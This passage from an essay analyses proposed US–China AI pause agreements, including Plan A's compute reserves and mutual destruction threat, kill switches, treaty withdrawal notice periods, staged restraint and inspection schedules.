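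As a compromise, each country could keep a small, agreed reserve of chips in storage. A complying state could then use its reserve to respond to another country's hidden programme, but the reserves would shorten everyone's breakout time.

### Plan A's growing compute and agreed reserve

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow AI development but let the number of chips grow enormously. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

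Both countries would stop training new models while they negotiated. They would then raise a shared limit on capability together, at the same rate, until AI systems were about as able as the best human experts. They would pause there in the mid-2030s and use those systems to work on safety. Developers would have to publish their methods but not their model weights.

#### How the plan would be undone

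Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal broke down, things should "kind of return to the pre-deal status quo". The two countries would therefore have to get rid of the data centres built since the deal, but keep an agreed reserve in "cold storage".

Each country would put its new data centres where its rival could reach them, to make the destruction likely. In the plan, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The United States would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia. The plan calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

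The rival might also control kill switches, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In a version Forethought describes, American chips stop unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages telling them to continue, and Chinese chips depend on similar messages from the United States.

By 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The reserves would follow the shares from before the deal, which were 80%, 8% and 12% respectively. After the destruction, the United States would therefore go from having less than twice as much compute as China to having ten times as much.

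The reserve needs maintenance, since at the 5% yearly failure rate assumed earlier, only about 60% of the chips would still work after ten years. These failures wouldn't change the balance much if both sides tested and repaired their chips equally well. One of the plan's authors suggests adding useful things that would outlast the agreement if it collapsed, such as safer models and chips that can run only those models.

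#### The case for adding chips

Plan A favours improving AI through more compute rather than better methods, partly because methods leak more easily. Plentiful compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. A secret programme, which might divert 0.5% of the world's compute, would also matter less when the other 99.5% is large and under inspection.

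The transparency also involves a trade-off between reassurance and exposure. Another co-author has estimated, under three rules for research, how much progress a secret programme could use and how much safety-relevant information would reach the outside world.

| Rule for research | Progress a secret programme could use | Safety-relevant information the outside world would get |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish training code and methods | 38% | 90% |
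| Isolated auditors publish redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

These are rough personal estimates, but the pattern is plausible. Publishing everything lets each side see what the other is doing, but it also gives a cheat many of the methods it needs. Plan A accepts this risk because it predicts that hidden programmes will have few chips.

#### What happens if the destruction fails

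Forethought calculates that a year's progress at the pre-deal pace might take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government would have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days. The violator could prepare by secretly disabling the kill switches.

Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either. Forethought points out that a violator with modern chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace them, so both sides would have to destroy their chip factories and robots too. By then, these might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies.

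A third power would complicate the threat. If Europe caught up, it might have to put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then depend on China to enforce the agreement against Europe.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying chips. In the scenario, when an American regulator wants to ban a Chinese training method, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The essay adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but only a panel of quarrelling experts could judge whether dangerous AI development had begun. A country might also use the kill switch for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI development. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both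 sides' chips.

One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loosely organised deal would improve on the present race. That is reasonable if the alternative is a race that will probably end in disaster, but it doesn't explain why a government should put much of its economy within its rival's reach before the two have agreed how to settle disputes.

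The destruction would not fully restore the old position either. China would keep the methods it had learned from published American research and, according to Forethought, would probably have caught up in chip technology. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks such gains would make the deal attractive to Beijing and unacceptable to Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would instead be unacceptable to Beijing.

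Hidden chips could also upset the balance after the destruction. If a secret programme had diverted 0.5% of the world's compute in 2033, when the total was a hundred times the pre-deal stock, it would have half as much compute as the whole world had before the deal, and more than six times China's official reserve. The plan's inspectors would track new chips from the factory, so the share of later production diverted should be much smaller than 0.5%, but it would have to be very much smaller for the reserves to be useful.

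Larsen thinks building more data centres makes sense only if secret programmes are a serious concern and governments can rely on both the verification and the destruction. Reliable destruction looks the least likely of these conditions, for the reasons Forethought gives. A version of Plan A that kept the reserves and inspections but froze total compute would leave less compute to destroy, though methods would still improve.

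#### How likely a breakdown is

One Plan A author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously decline in its first ten years. A colleague estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret programme overtakes the deal or is on course to. Both estimates come from people who favour the plan, and there is no record of similar agreements to check them against.

If the yearly risk were constant, a 50% chance of failure over ten years would mean about a 7% chance each year and a 29% chance within five years. *Introducing Plan A* cites some history to support this pessimism. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before lapsing, but the Iran deal barely lasted two years.

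One argument in the plan against a complete and permanent halt is that it might collapse, and the race might then resume in worse conditions. By this reasoning, people who think an agreement could last should prefer the halt, and those who think it will fail should use the time to make AI safer. But a high chance of failure is also a reason to keep the compute from growing, because it makes how the agreement ends as important as what happens while it lasts.

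### Leaving with notice

Most arms treaties let a state leave legally. Without that option, a government that changed its mind would have to break the treaty, perhaps in secret. A notice period gives the other members time to prepare for the departure or persuade the state to stay.

Finke examined the exit rules of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. The rules mostly set out how one state may leave, and none of the treaties lists conditions for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose. New START required three months' notice and the original START six. The treaty banning nuclear weapons requires 12 months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Several treaties also require a departing state to explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

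For an AI agreement, Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre. This is fairly short: about 72% of the 86 international agreements studied by Koremenos and Nau (2010) required longer. Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. If no outside country could, Finke would omit that right, partly because countries have disputed whether others left earlier treaties legitimately.

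A four-month wait suits a high limit on training. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, an outsider could do the largest permitted run in 29 days on 1,000 H100s, without first building a large data centre. The resulting model wouldn't be as good as those the members already had, but the outsider could keep training larger ones while a member waited for permission to respond.

The notice period also has to be long enough for the states that stay. By the earlier estimates, four months is plenty for a state whose chips are serving customers, but barely enough for one whose chips are in storage. A state with only empty buildings will still be waiting for chips when the departing state begins training. An agreement that requires deeper cuts therefore needs a longer notice period, unless members are allowed to start preparing as soon as one of them gives notice.

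None of this helps against a state that cheats without giving notice, but the victim wouldn't have to wait to respond. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party to a two-party treaty entitles the other to suspend it, as the United States did with the INF Treaty. Governments would still need to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach, because otherwise a state that wanted to leave quickly could accuse its rival of one.

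North Korea found another way around a notice period. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended the announcement one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that it had to wait only the one remaining day. Many governments still don't accept that the withdrawal was legitimate. An AI agreement could prevent this by stating that a suspended notice expires and that any new notice restarts the full period.

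### Restraint in stages

Governments can choose their final level of restraint after an agreement has begun. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and introduces the full limits later. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recommends a similar start for the United States, Russia and China, with "overtures in word and deed" to test one another's intentions.

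Stages fit Kydd's idea of costly signals, because each side can learn something from a step before either risks much. They also give governments a way to deal with Montgomery's problem, since a state can accept a longer restart delay once better monitoring has shortened its detection delay. The next table uses invented numbers, with a fixed breakout time of 12 months and a one-month margin.

| Stage of monitoring | Detection and decision | Longest safe restart delay | What both states could do with their chips |
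|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations only | 9 months | 2 months | Keep them serving customers |
| Regular inspections | 5 months | 6 months | Store many of them near powered buildings |
| Continuous monitoring | 2 months | 9 months | Give up many of them but keep powered buildings |

If the states instead gave up chips before the inspectors were ready, they would need nine months to detect a violation and decide how to respond, then up to nine more to restart. The violator would have finished six months before that. Each stage should also last long enough to test the monitoring, for instance by having one government, with the other's permission, try to hide a small group of chips.

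The later stages are harder to undo, so governments should expect more reluctance at each one. That reluctance can be useful. If a state refuses to go beyond declarations after its rival has complied for two years, it reveals something about its intentions, and the rival has risked little to find out.

### Scheduled restarts

A fixed end date removes one of the problems of 1961, when American officials feared that visible preparations would look like bad faith. If everyone expects training to resume on a known date, a country can prepare in the open. The date also limits how long rivals have to catch up through hidden programmes.

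Finke would set the agreement's first term at five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safe development, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A deadline has drawbacks too. As Finke notes, companies that expected the limits to expire could use the final months to prepare for a much larger effort, which would make the restart more dangerous. They would also know when to press governments not to renew. And a state has less to lose by cheating in the last month than in the first, because little cooperation is left to forfeit.

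Members could reduce the rush by raising the limit gradually, which is how Finke expects an agreement to relax. If they started at MIRI's limit and tripled it every six months, the limit would pass 5 × 10²⁶ operations at the sixth increase, after three years. Ending the limits suddenly would allow a training run of that size on the first day. With gradual increases, members could also stop at any step if the new models proved dangerous.

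Gradual increases also keep engineers in practice and give them a reason to maintain large clusters. But each increase brings the members closer to dangerous models and so shortens breakout time. The increases should therefore depend on better monitoring as well as progress in safety.

### Detection standards that tighten

If compute grows during a pause, inspectors have to find violations sooner each year. An agreement could require this faster detection from the start. The table uses the catch-up times from Gan's model and assumes that the decision and restart together take two months. It also assumes that each inspection has a 20% chance of exposing a violation, so inspectors need 11 visits for a 90% chance of finding it in time.

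| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Time left for detection (months) | Longest interval between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 28 days |
| 12 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 18 days |
| 24 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 10 days |

The inspectors could improve each visit instead of visiting nearly three times as often. If each visit had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, four would be enough, and a visit every four weeks would still meet the standard after two years. Governments would probably accept this more readily than visits every ten days, as long as the better inspections didn't expose more military secrets. Matched safety research could also help, because in Gan's model it makes both countries willing to pay more for monitoring.

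The standard needs a penalty milder than ending the agreement. If inspectors fell behind, the members could stop adding chips until the inspectors caught up. The pause would burden both sides, and neither would have to accuse the other of cheating. The time left to respond would also shrink more slowly while they fixed the problem.
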